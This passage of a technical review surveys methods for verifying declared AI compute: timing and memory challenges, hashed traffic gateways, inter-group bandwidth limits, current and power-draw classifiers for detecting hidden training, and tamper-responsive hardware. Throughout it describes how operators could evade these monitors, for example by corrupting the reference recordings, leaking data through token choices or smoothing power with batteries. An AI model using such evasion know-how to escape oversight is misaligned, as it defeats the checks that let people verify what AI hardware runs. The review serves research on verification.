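The largest model roughly doubled the puzzle's time, but a declared model would also slow the puzzle down, so the verifier would have to know how much of the delay the declared model should cause. The time some puzzles take also depends more on the kind of work running beside them than on its size. On the T4, an older GPU, a puzzle that uses the ordinary arithmetic units instead of the matrix units took 5.13 seconds alone, 9.25 seconds beside a model occupying 9 gigabytes, and 6.04 seconds beside one occupying 12 gigabytes.

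An operator could also pause its hidden work whenever a puzzle arrived. Sending puzzles continuously would make this impractical, but it uses more power and noticeably slows the declared serving.

Monfared and colleagues' memory test interferes much less with the GPU's other calculations. It works as follows:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress.
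2. At a random time, it sends a set of fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU uses these numbers and the stored data to compute a series of hashes, then returns one hash of the results.
4. The verifier checks the hash and the response time.

An operator can still give the right answer after moving the random data to the host's memory to make room for a hidden model. But the GPU then has to fetch the data over a slower connection, which added more than 350 milliseconds in tests with 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. That is far longer than the 0.2-millisecond delay from which SAGE detected an extra instruction, and a verifier could easily measure it over an ordinary network.

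The test detects hidden work only if that work needs memory occupied by the random data. The team's H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory, of which the random data left 36 free. The 72-billion-weight model needed about 48 gigabytes and pushed some of the random data out, which slowed the response. The smaller models fitted in the free memory.

A verifier could help prevent hidden training by filling spare memory, since training needs several times as much memory as serving the same model. But honest operators also use spare memory, mainly to store intermediate results for more users. In the earlier decode example, the weights alone take up 70 of the 80 gigabytes on each H100, so the verifier could fill little of the rest without making the declared service worse.

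All these tests run on the operator's hardware, which is their main weakness. The operator could pass a puzzle to another GPU and return that GPU's answer. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding differences, but it identifies only the model of GPU, so the operator could still use another GPU of the same model. For the memory test, the substitute would also need a copy of the random data. If every declared accelerator held different data, the operator would need a lot of spare memory to cheat on a large scale. The operator might also move the data to a neighbouring GPU over NVLink, which would probably cause a smaller delay than moving it to the host. The reported gap is only between GPU memory and host memory.

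Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proof. They set no pass/fail thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations. A slow answer could be a reason to inspect a server, but by itself it would be weak evidence of a violation.

### Committing to all the traffic

A hidden workload is of limited use to the operator if its results can't leave the data centre. To keep those results from leaving unnoticed, Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all incoming and outgoing data. They specify a gateway device that taps every connection between the accelerators and the outside world. The device sits behind the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so it can usually record the prompts and answers themselves.

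Network packets contain fields, such as port numbers, that the operator could use to send hidden messages. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the operator and the verifier help to generate. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that the operator can't encode messages in the gaps between them. The gateway then hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The operator keeps the original data.

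The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data it covers. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and the first two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends both prompts and answers to a separate facility, so the verifier never sees the text. The facility checks them against the hash and runs M again to see whether it produces the same answers.

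Hashing tokens in larger groups requires fewer hashes, but the facility must repeat more work for each check. Larger groups also protect users' privacy, because if each hash covered only one token, a verifier could hash every possible token and look for a match.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. In a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The verifier would need 200 petabytes for hashes if it kept one for every packet. The hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

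For the thousand declared accelerators, the same assumptions give about 35 terabytes of data and 5.5 terabytes of hashes a day. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would reduce the hashes to 37 gigabytes a day. Sending several tokens in each packet would also reduce the operator's storage, so the published figures are deliberately high.

So far the gateway is only a specification, and nobody has shown that the complete design works or withstands a determined attack. Companies already sell network taps and hashing hardware that work at the necessary speeds, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design also depends on data having no other way out of the building, including by radio or by signals sent through the power lines.

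Some information could still leak through the operator's choices between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token if the facility has to tolerate rounding differences. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rates, the thousand accelerators would need about 65 days to export a 140-gigabyte model. Kernels that make M's answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode messages in the points where answers break off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about a kilobit a day from the larger cluster.

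Even a perfect gateway would limit only the export of results, not the computation. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it in the data centre until withdrawing from the agreement. It could also use the model to answer one important question and send the answer out in a few bytes. The design does not limit hidden incoming messages, so the operator could hide instructions or training data in ordinary prompts.

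Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful checks would show that the operator had no time or spare computing power for hidden work. That conclusion requires an estimate of how much computing power the declared serving left unused. The traffic record can provide a reliable count of the tokens the accelerators served, but the verifier still needs compute accounting for the rest of the calculation.

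### Limiting bandwidth between groups

Scher and Thiergart propose making large hidden training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of accelerators can exchange data. In their example, each group has 128 H100s with fast connections inside the group, but only 1 megabit a second to and from the outside. Inspections and cameras could confirm the wiring without exposing the operator's code or data.

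The proposal relies on the large difference between the traffic needed for training and for serving. Scher and Thiergart use the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 as an example. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group must send and receive about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group that serves the model needs only about 85 kilobytes a second for its incoming tokens, 1.5 million times less.

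Developers can train with much less communication by letting each group do many training steps before it exchanges results, and by compressing what it sends. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces traffic by a factor of 100, which leaves 13.1 megabytes a second. Their limit of 1 megabit a second, or 125 kilobytes, is about 100 times lower but still enough for text. At that speed, one compressed exchange of 8.12 gigabytes would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes.

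Pipeline parallelism would also be too slow. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit would allow about 1,250 tokens a second even with 100-fold savings, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training.

The limit would also make it impractical to load a model, since the weights of the largest Llama 3 would take 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use this connection to exchange training results. But at Llama's training speed, about 28,000 steps would pass in 48 hours. The experiments Scher and Thiergart cite used at most 500 steps between exchanges, and one of them found worse results at 500 than at 125.

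*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that newer training methods undermine bandwidth limits because they need 100 times less communication. Scher and Thiergart's example already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, so a 100-fold reduction alone doesn't defeat it. Further improvements might, and the verifier would have to keep revising the limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear how far low-communication methods can keep up with ordinary frontier training.

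Changes in how developers train models may be a bigger problem. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text. Separate groups could each generate text and send it to one central group without exceeding the bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart warned that limits might lose much of their effect if generating training data became most of the cost of training. The limit would also be too low for many services that produce images or video.

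A bandwidth limit doesn't show what happens inside a group, either. The thousand accelerators would form about eight groups of 128, and an operator could still use one group for a separate training run. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months. The limit therefore reduces the size of the largest practical hidden run, but the verifier still has to account for what each group does.

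### Accelerators the verifier doesn't know about

All these methods work only on accelerators that the verifier knows about. An operator could also cheat on the declared accelerators by solving their timing puzzles on hidden ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes comparing declared clusters with records of where chips have gone. If suppliers delivered 1,200 accelerators to an operator that declared 1,000, inspectors could look for the other 200. It also proposes using satellite and aerial images and visiting suspicious sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, but an operator might try to hide one inside an industrial site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter.

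Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so there are fewer places to monitor, whereas an operator might spread a large run across many smaller sites to avoid detection. Tracking chips is particularly important for clusters the size of the declared one. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which would be much harder to spot from the air than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

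## Power and current as independent evidence

An accelerator can't compute without drawing power. If the verifier owns the meter on the supply cable, the reading doesn't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls, whereas timing challenges and attestation reports both depend on the operator's chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent on-chip readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else. Better analysis software would not reveal this. An external probe also has drawbacks, because the verifier needs physical access to the hardware, protection against tampering and probably a permanent presence on site. The operator still decides what the accelerators run and how power reaches them, so it can influence the power draw even if it can't falsify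 the reading.

A verifier could use such a meter to find out what kind of work the accelerators did from how the current rises and falls, or how much work they did from the total energy. One instrument may not provide both. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used, for example, measures only changes in current, so it can't measure total energy.

### Recognising training

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the supply cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered inference and three forms of training on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, along with 25 other workloads such as sorting and copying data.

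They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. The forest uses only the current's pattern, not its strength. The pattern includes how much of the variation falls into each frequency band and how often the current rises and falls. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the optimiser update, when the chip probably spends most of its time waiting for memory.

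The forest classified 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models it had not seen. Always answering "training" would have been correct 55% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp held out individual models, although Kimpson describes them as unseen model families. Their collection includes three Qwen3 models, so the forest may have learned from close relatives of a model it was tested on. Accuracy was still about 95% when using one sample in 256, which suggests that a much slower instrument would be enough.

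A bigger limitation is that the inference recordings resemble prefill and contain no decode, although real servers spend a lot of time on decode.

The team made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. In each test, they trained the forest on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the other. Adding a rule based on the optimiser's brief drop in current raised the lower figure to at least 98%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which the team reports speeds.

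*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a much wider range of hardware, covering nine types of NVIDIA GPU from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, the researchers read nine of the GPU's built-in measurements, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Taking these readings doesn't slow the work or expose the model's weights or data. Across 1,404 runs, a random forest separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the random forest's training examples, accuracy on that type was above 99%.

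Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the classifier to detect it. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on families of disguise it had not seen. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings, detection fell to 43–87%. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread across several GPUs, although the largest test used only eight.

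The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If that rate applied to every 30-second period on the thousand declared accelerators, it would produce about 88,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but would then miss more training.

Because the readings come from the chip, this study doesn't provide evidence independent of the operator. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the counters, the hardware signs the readings before sending them, and attestation covers the monitoring software. But their success on unfamiliar GPUs makes it more plausible that patterns in externally measured current would also generalize to unfamiliar GPUs.

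Applying a classifier to different workloads may be harder. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published forests on his own recordings from an H200. The forest trained on disguised examples labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other made this mistake on only 2.4% of prefill, but completely missed a training run hidden alongside inference.

### Comparing the current with declared work

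Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. As Scher and Thiergart suggested, the verifier records the declared work on the operator's hardware and later flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings, which are called the reference.

Kimpson tested this on one H200 with an external current probe and a language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The method has three steps:

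1. Software called an isolation forest learns from recordings of the declared work. It divides them at random, over and over. A five-second window of current that only a few divisions separate from the rest is unusual and gets a high score.
2. The verifier scores a separate set of declared recordings and sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it.
3. The monitor scores a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

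The recordings lasted 23.4 hours. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training within declared inference, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. He excluded four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a thousand accelerators would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The rate for busy servers is uncertain, because less than half an hour of the test was decode and nearly all the rest was idle. The decode results are consistent with any rate up to about six false alarms an hour.

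A real deployment would be much harder in other ways. Kimpson's tests ran on one GPU and used a model about 400 times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples. He didn't adapt the disguises to his monitor, and he left out the disguise that most reduced detection in the other two studies. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while undeclared work, including hidden training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so an operator that could slightly lower the score of its hidden work might escape detection.

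An alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work, not that training took place. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a training program that threw away every weight update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration.

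### Why the reference is the weak point

The verifier has to record the reference on the operator's hardware while the operator controls what runs there. If the reference is incomplete, the monitor may fail in a way that is easy to notice. For example, when Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

Other errors are much harder to notice. In another test, Kimpson trained the isolation forest on decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idling. The forest gave idling high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to work perfectly from the outside.

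An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is set so that 5% of the declared recordings exceed it, so if slightly more than 5% of those recordings are training, the threshold can rise into the range of training's own scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, the monitor could no longer detect any of the hidden run that most resembled inference. When training made up 7% of the recordings that the forest learns from, the monitor missed every window of a separate run of ordinary fine-tuning.

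The verifier can test for this by doing its own training run. If the monitor doesn't flag that run, something is wrong with the reference. The faulty monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of such a run, while the working monitor flagged all of it.

A successful test can still be misleading, because ordinary training is relatively easy to recognise. With the 18 added windows, the monitor flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. The known training run used in the test therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden training would.

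It is better to prevent a corrupt reference in the first place. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. A reference made from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. Attesting a narrow serving program with no training code could also help keep training out of the recordings.

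Every workload the operator declares has to be in the reference. This is manageable for a server that runs one model, but a fleet with many models and constantly changing demand would need far more recordings. Kimpson didn't test how quickly the recording work would grow.

### One meter for a data centre

Each of the thousand declared accelerators would need one of these probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the supply to the whole facility. In a large training run, the accelerators all compute and then all exchange gradients, roughly once a second, so total power rises and falls with each training step. Inference doesn't have this shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

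The rhythm of training can drift as hardware heats up or one slow machine delays the others, so a test that looks for a fixed rhythm works poorly. In the simulations, one such test detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The team instead adapted a method from sonar. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each possible rhythm is in each piece. It then looks for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece without changing speed too quickly. Training produces a rhythm like this, while inference mostly produces scattered peaks.

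When the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. That is about three false alarms a day for one facility. The meter needs only two readings a second, provided each reading averages the power over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked against this detection method. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, hiding training this way increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

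All the power data came from simulations, and the team designed the inference workloads it simulated. Other equipment with a regular cycle could trigger a false alarm, because the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself. The operator also controls the wiring between the accelerators and the meter, and could install a battery there large enough to smooth out the rhythm completely. The simulations didn't include such a battery.

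### How much hidden work the energy allows

Detecting training doesn't tell the verifier how much work ran. In a separate paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden computation would remain possible even with a perfect energy meter. Suppose a machine performs D declared operations and H hidden ones. The total energy is

E = a × D + b × H + E₀

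where a is the average energy for a declared operation, b is the average energy for a hidden one, and E₀ is the overhead for everything else, such as cooling and current that leaks through idle circuits. The meter supplies E and the declaration supplies D. The verifier knows a, b and E₀ only within ranges, because they depend on how the operator runs the machine.

An honest operator could use as much as a_max × D + E₀_max, so the verifier can't treat any reading up to that level as suspicious. A dishonest operator could do the declared work for as little energy as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden operations. This gives the energy limit:

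H ≤ [(a_max − a_min) × D + (E₀_max − E₀_min)] ÷ b_min

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let M be the number of operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, and let h be D ÷ M, the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. If the hidden work uses a format in which the machine is g times as fast, the capacity limit is

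H ≤ (1 − h) × g × M

Both limits apply, so the most work the operator can hide is the smaller of the two. Kimpson and colleagues divide that amount by M and call the result β. If β is 0.2, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 20% of the machine's capacity.

If a machine can do 12 operations in the declared format and the declared work consists of six, that work takes half the time. In the other half, the machine could do 12 hidden operations in a format twice as fast. The capacity limit is therefore 12 ÷ 12 = 1, so a half-busy machine has room for as many hidden operations as it could do in the declared format at full capacity. Whether the operator can hide that much depends on the energy limit, which requires measurements.

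### Measurements on an A100

Each switch of a transistor uses energy, and different calculations cause different amounts of switching. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation varies on A100 GPUs. The number format mattered most, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two, because zeros cause little switching.

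The team assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared number format, here 16-bit. A declared operation then takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). To find the energy for hidden work, they repeated a ten-second test with the same declared work and gradually added hidden operations. The hidden operations that used the least energy were 8-bit operations on zeros, for which they use a lower limit of 0.51 picojoules. The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, including an allowance for measurement error, depending on what the GPU had just been doing.

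At 312 trillion operations a second, the A100's 16-bit peak, hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each would use 159 watts. For the half-busy machine, the two parts of the energy limit are

- declared work: 0.5 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.07
- overhead: (101.0 − 59.8) ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26

Together they allow hidden work equal to 1.33 times the machine's capacity. The A100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the capacity limit is 1, and β is therefore 1.

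As declared work increases, the operator can disguise more energy use as part of it but has less time for hidden work. The worst case occurs where these two limits meet, when declared work uses about 42% of capacity and β is 1.16. The operator could then hide about 3.1 × 10^19 operations a day on one A100 without using more energy than an honest run might.

That figure assumes the operator can reach the lowest energy use for declared work, hidden work and overhead at the same time, which may be impossible. The team therefore also built a real example, in which two runs performed the same declared operations and used about the same energy, but one also did hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case on this hardware is thus at least 0.41 and, if the measured ranges are right, at most 1.16.

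The ranges could be too narrow. On the cluster, the team couldn't control the GPU's clock speed, which affects its voltage and therefore the energy each operation uses. They also read the energy from the GPU's own counter, because this was a laboratory test of their own hardware. A meter on the supply cable would also measure losses in power conversion and the energy used for cooling, which would widen the range for overhead and raise β.

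### What would narrow the bound

More information about the declared work, or safe assumptions about the hidden work, would lower β. Kimpson and colleagues add these restrictions one at a time, and each row in the table also includes all the restrictions above it:

| Restriction | What it supplies | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | A declared operation takes 1.10–2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
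| The verifier repeats the declared work under the same operating conditions | The uncertainty shrinks to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles a layer of a real language model | A hidden operation takes at least 2.53 picojoules, up from 0.51 | 0.071 |
| The GPU is in use throughout | The overhead varies by 31.3 watts instead of 41.2 | 0.059 |

Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed; otherwise β stays at about 1. The team says no method of observing the clock is ready for use, though an antenna near the rack might eventually pick it up. The uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption, based on differences of 2–3% between GPUs of the same model. If the verifier's hardware came from another manufacturer and the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

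The restriction on hidden work lowers β the most after that, but the verifier can't check it with a meter. The restriction is based on measurements of two configurations of one 8-bit layer, and other useful work might take less energy. Kimpson and colleagues also test a milder assumption, that hidden training uses a 16-bit format. With only the declared format confirmed, this assumption lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66. They consider it reasonable because training a frontier model in the A100's 8-bit integer format isn't practical. The assumption would be less safe on newer chips, which have an 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used for much of V3's training.

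Whether 0.059 is low enough depends on the size of the cluster. Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the bound to several GPUs, but if each of a thousand A100s could hide that share of its capacity, together they could perform 10^24 hidden operations in about 21 months. With 100,000 A100s, it would take less than a week. At 1.16, a thousand A100s would need only about a month. The verifier would therefore still need the other forms of compute accounting for a large facility.

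Every value of β also assumes that the declared work ran. An operator that skipped it could use the energy and machine time meant for it on other work. In the half-busy example, the energy limit would rise to about 2.4 and the capacity limit to 2, so the operator could hide twice as much work. The meter would still show a total that an honest run could have produced. To rule this out, the verifier has to confirm the declared operations in another way, for example by recomputing a random sample of them.

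## Where the observer sits and who can trust it

Either the operator or the verifier could corrupt the device that recomputes these samples. If the operator can give it false data, it will approve a false operation graph. If the verifier has hidden a transmitter inside, the device could leak the operator's weights.

Petrie and Aarne give the observer's job to the guarantee processor and put it in a secure enclosure with the accelerator. The enclosure is meant to reveal or defeat physical tampering. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) want the processor and enclosure to support claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past.

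A guarantee processor can take measurements from the side, or it can sit on the accelerator's main data path as an interlock. An interlock can block data as well as read it, and its designers need to know less about the accelerator's internals. But it has to keep up with the link, so engineers may have to replace it when links get faster. Ansari says it is an open question how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through one processor, and adds that a single processor is also a single point of failure.

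Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of a Blackwell chip's multiprocessors, which they count as 192, so that it could repeat about 0.5% of the chip's work. For a B200 doing 16-bit work at full speed, that is about 12 trillion operations a second, which is a lot for a device that outsiders are meant to be able to audit. They say a slower processor could work. Freivalds' test would reduce the arithmetic the processor has to do.

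### Five positions

| Position | What it can read directly | What the verifier must take on trust | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Instructions, memory and internal state | The chip's proprietary design and its manufacture | 3.7–7.9 years for new circuits; less for a firmware update |
| Memory stack | Stored weights, activations and gradients | The memory maker, and records of which instructions ran | After manufacturers add programmable processors to the memory |
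| Network card | Traffic between servers | The accelerator's replies to memory reads | 2–4 years if it fits existing systems easily |
| Management controller | Power use and the state of the board | Replies to memory reads, and other components' reports of traffic | Similar, with less disruption |
| Software only | Programs and data that pass through the host | The chipmakers' enclaves, and that nobody has attacked them physically | Soonest |

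NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processor cores. Some of them run a management system with full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. NVIDIA could in principle use these cores for verification by updating their firmware. An attacker would also find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. But auditors would struggle to check firmware on a proprietary chip, and an operator might get false firmware past secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature.

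Ansari describes another on-die design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker couldn't bypass the system by disabling one block, but no single tamper-proof boundary would protect them all.

The memory stack is an attractive place for the observer because all leading accelerators use stacked memory. A processor there could take snapshots of the weights and recheck samples of the results. Current stacks have little or no programmable processing, although Petrie and Aarne report that major manufacturers such as Samsung are trying to add it.

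A management controller monitors a server's hardware. On some recent servers it is a plug-in module that the operator can replace without changing the motherboard. It affects performance less than a network card does, so a modified version would be easier to introduce. It is also off the main data path, so an operator could more easily give it false readings.

Software running in a confidential virtual machine could perform the same checks on existing servers. It wouldn't stop the operator from running other software, and physical attacks are a serious weakness. Schneier reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attack called TEE.fail defeated three chipmakers' latest protections with a small, cheap device placed between a memory chip and its slot.

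Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's racks, and its Nitro system uses network cards to separate customers' virtual machines. But large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting traffic, and replacing them would be expensive.

### Reading traffic and reading memory

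When an accelerator sends data to another server, the data passes through the network card. The card can read or hash the data in its own buffer, without relying on the accelerator to report what it sent.

The accelerator's memory is elsewhere in the server, so the card reads it through direct memory access (DMA). The card sends a request for a particular address over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's components, and the accelerator returns the contents. The request and the reply may pass through several components, and a sophisticated operator could modify one of these components to return numbers from a clean copy of M while the accelerator works on something else. NVIDIA's confidential mode has also blocked this kind of access, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

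The traffic can sometimes make up for unreliable memory reads. Suppose a server holds a few layers of M. The card recorded the weights when they arrived from storage, and it can read the incoming activations and outgoing results. The guarantee processor can recompute a sample of those results to test the declared work without reading the accelerator's memory. This doesn't help with work that starts and ends inside the server. If the operator trained a small model there, the memory reads would be the card's main evidence, and the operator could falsify them.

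A network card also has no direct access to NVLink traffic. In a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, separate switches carry that traffic, and the hosts send kernels to their GPUs without using the card. Modified cards could therefore form an interlock around the rack, but not around each accelerator. Every connection out of the rack would need a modified card, including those to the front-end network. The method described earlier for counting operations across machines would then have to treat the whole rack as one source.

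Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake an entire operation graph when memory reads can be falsified but network traffic can't. They suggest comparing the graph with kernels, timing and power use, since an operator faking the graph would have to keep all of these consistent.

### Encrypted links between accelerators

Once data leaves the enclosure, someone could read it, change it or divert it to an undeclared machine. Petrie and Aarne therefore want guarantee processors to encrypt the links between accelerators. Setting up a cluster would work roughly like this:

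1. The operator declares which accelerators may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor finds the public keys of its permitted receivers, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts the key separately for each receiver and sends it.
4. The receivers use the session key to decrypt the traffic and check that nobody has changed it.

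An undeclared accelerator has no session key, so it can't read the traffic. The key exchange also shows which accelerators are working together. O'Gara and colleagues note that the same mechanism could limit the number of accelerators in a cluster.

Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, which keeps the system fast. But an operator that broke into one device could read or forge traffic from every accelerator that sends data to it. Occasional signatures with the sender's private key would make forgery harder. Some network switches do calculations on the data they carry, so they would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt it.

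To estimate the cost, Petrie and Aarne use AES-GCM, a common method that both hides data and reveals changes to it. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting changes. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. The same sum gives:

| Traffic | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
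|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | About 3% |
| Accelerator memory | 3 TB | About 11% |

The PCIe calculation in the first version of Petrie and Aarne's report has a misprint. It repeats the memory figure of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the hardware and energy that encryption would need, and they don't mean training would run 3% or 11% slower. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the data more efficiently. AES-GCM also lets the sender do most of the encryption before the data is ready, which keeps the delay short.

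Which figure applies depends on what the enclosure surrounds. If it surrounds the processor chip but not the memory, the memory traffic needs encryption. If it surrounds the whole accelerator, the NVLink traffic needs encryption. An enclosure around a rack leaves only the slower network links exposed.

A less demanding option is to authenticate a secret random selection of the data blocks. If the receivers check one block in 100 and the operator alters 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An operator that needs to alter only one block would escape detection 99% of the time. This method also leaves the data readable. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those that carry operation counts.

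NVIDIA's newest racks already encrypt NVLink, as VentureBeat reported. For verification, the guarantee processors would also have to control or check the key exchange.

### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure shows a later inspector that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts immediately, for example by erasing its secret keys or destroying the accelerator.

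Tamper evidence can be enough to check a claim about the past, such as "These accelerators served M yesterday," because inspectors only need to know whether the log is still reliable. Seals, cameras and random visits could make it risky to open many enclosures in secret. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be broken without leaving evidence, so using several methods together would be sensible.

A promise about future use needs more than a seal that shows tampering. An operator might guarantee that its accelerators will never train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then openly abandon the agreement. A broken seal wouldn't deter it, so the promise is binding only if the enclosure disables the accelerator before the operator can bypass the guarantee processor.

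Protecting secrets also requires an immediate response to tampering, because an inspector who later finds a broken seal can't recover stolen weights. Erasing the keys and data may be enough, without destroying the chip.

Many tamper-responsive enclosures have a fine conductive mesh in their walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties and triggers the response. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain that a battery-powered circuit usually monitors the enclosure, and that the disadvantages of this approach have often discouraged its use. A physically unclonable function needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny variations in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks are faster.

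Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying an accelerator with capacitors that release a damaging voltage, microscopic fuses throughout the chip, or a material that burns when triggered. Capacitors could be added to existing hardware, while the fuses would have to be designed into the chip. Because operators would have good reason to worry about sabotage, Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely, though a false alarm could still destroy a working accelerator.

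In April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they don't know how much each one would cost to break. The cost per device matters because stealing a model might require breaking into only one accelerator, while a large forbidden training run might require breaking into thousands.

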